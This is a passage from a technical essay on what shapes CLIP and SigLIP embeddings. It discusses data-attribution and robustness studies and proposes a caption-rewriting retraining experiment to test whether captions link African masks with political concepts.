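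Another of their experiments is relevant to the quasi-archive claim. They chose 1,000 training pairs, then retrained one model without those pairs and another without the pairs that most influenced them. Removing the influential pairs weakened the match between the chosen images and their captions far more than removing the chosen pairs themselves. The second model may have lost more pairs in total, since each chosen pair can have several influential ones. Still, the result fits Boisnard's view that CLIP learns regularities more than individual contents.

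For the masks, a method like this could list the LAION pairs that do most to connect a given mask with "political engaged", but these pairs would only be possible causes. The scores are based on an existing model's embeddings, so they are higher for pairs that the model already represents as similar to the mask, whether or not those pairs created the association. Testing whether they did would require retraining the model without them.

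### Retraining: the example of robustness

CLIP became known for staying accurate on unfamiliar kinds of test image. On ImageNetV2, a newly collected version of the ImageNet test, ordinary classifiers lost about 12 percentage points of accuracy and CLIP lost 6. To isolate the cause, *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) considered five explanations: the size of the training set, the mix of images, learning from language, the wording of prompts and the contrastive loss.

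The comparison used effective robustness, which is a model's accuracy on the new test minus the accuracy expected of an ordinary ImageNet model with the same accuracy on the original test. This keeps a model from seeming robust just because it is more accurate overall.

"Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)" tested the effect of language by training two models on the same 463,622 ImageNet photographs, with the same type of image encoder. One was a CLIP model trained on the photographs' original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags, and the other was an ordinary classifier trained on the usual labels. The two were about equally robust, and both were much less robust than OpenAI's CLIP. Starting the CLIP model with OpenAI's text encoder raised its accuracy but not its effective robustness.

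Next, they removed almost all the language from a data set known to produce robust models. They trained an image encoder on nearly 15 million Flickr photographs without captions, then fine-tuned it as a classifier on the 11% whose captions contained the name of exactly one ImageNet class. The classifier reached 35.7% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 37.9% for CLIP trained on all the captions, and had similar effective robustness.

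Differences in prompts did not explain the robustness advantage, even across more than a hundred variations, and other contrastive methods trained on ImageNet showed little or no robustness. Earlier studies had found that shrinking a training set at random lowers accuracy without changing effective robustness. Fang and colleagues concluded that the mix of training images was the main cause of the advantage.

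The argument works mostly by elimination. ImageNet and the Flickr collection differ in many ways, so the study shows that the choice of images matters but not which images matter. The later experiment with LAION-Natural tested the effect of drawings and paintings more specifically by removing them from the data.

The finding that language made no difference does not hold for every property of a model. Fang and colleagues also trained CLIP on the same photographs with template captions such as "A photo of a payphone". Accuracy on ImageNet rose from 31.5% to 50.5%, but effective robustness did not improve. An association between masks and politics is more likely than effective robustness to depend on captions, because little in the shape of a mask suggests politics.

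### A test for the art captions

Boisnard's explanation for the masks is that political captions moved African art towards "political engaged", while aesthetic captions kept Western art away from it. Retraining could test this. Researchers would start from an open collection of image-caption pairs and keep its images fixed. They would find the pairs that show African masks or European paintings, set aside any copies of the test artworks, and use a language model to rewrite the captions in four ways.

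| Version | Captions for African masks | Captions for European paintings |
|---|---|---|
| Original | unchanged | unchanged |
| Control | reworded, same content | reworded, same content |
| Less political masks | form, material and date only | reworded, same content |
| More political paintings | reworded, same content | political background added |

The control is necessary because a language model's captions tend to be longer and cleaner than alt-text, and this difference alone might move the embeddings. Every version should keep the words "African mask" where the original had them, so that the models do not simply become worse at recognising masks.

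Models would need to be trained on each version of the data with both CLIP's loss and SigLIP's, because Boisnard's comparison mixed the effect of the loss with that of the data. Training three models for each combination, 24 in all, would show how much scores vary by chance. If one pair in 100,000 shows an African mask, DataComp's smallest pool contains only about 128 such pairs, so the 128-million-pair pool would be a better choice. Training a model on that pool would take ten times the four hours needed for the smallest, so all 24 would need roughly 960 hours on one processor, which a university group could manage.

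The outcome to measure is the masks' rank among the test artworks, or their centred score, averaged over several wordings of the political axis. If the rewriting cuts political wording in the mask captions to a tenth, the masks' scores would fall by 0.023 in an ideal model at a temperature of 0.01. That is almost as large as the score OpenAI's CLIP gives the most political work. The scores would probably fall less in a real model, because its associations for masks also come from similar-looking pictures whose captions stayed the same.

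If the masks fell well below their position in the control, and the paintings rose when their captions became political, that would prove that captions can cause such associations. If the masks stayed where they were under both losses, and the models still recognised them, Boisnard's explanation would be much less plausible. The association might then come from the masks' resemblance to Cubist paintings, or from links between the words "African" and "political" in captions unrelated to art. A difference under only one loss would show that the training objective affects how strongly captions shape the space.

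A positive result would still not prove that this happened in SigLIP. To prove it, someone at Google would have to count how WebLI's captions describe African masks.
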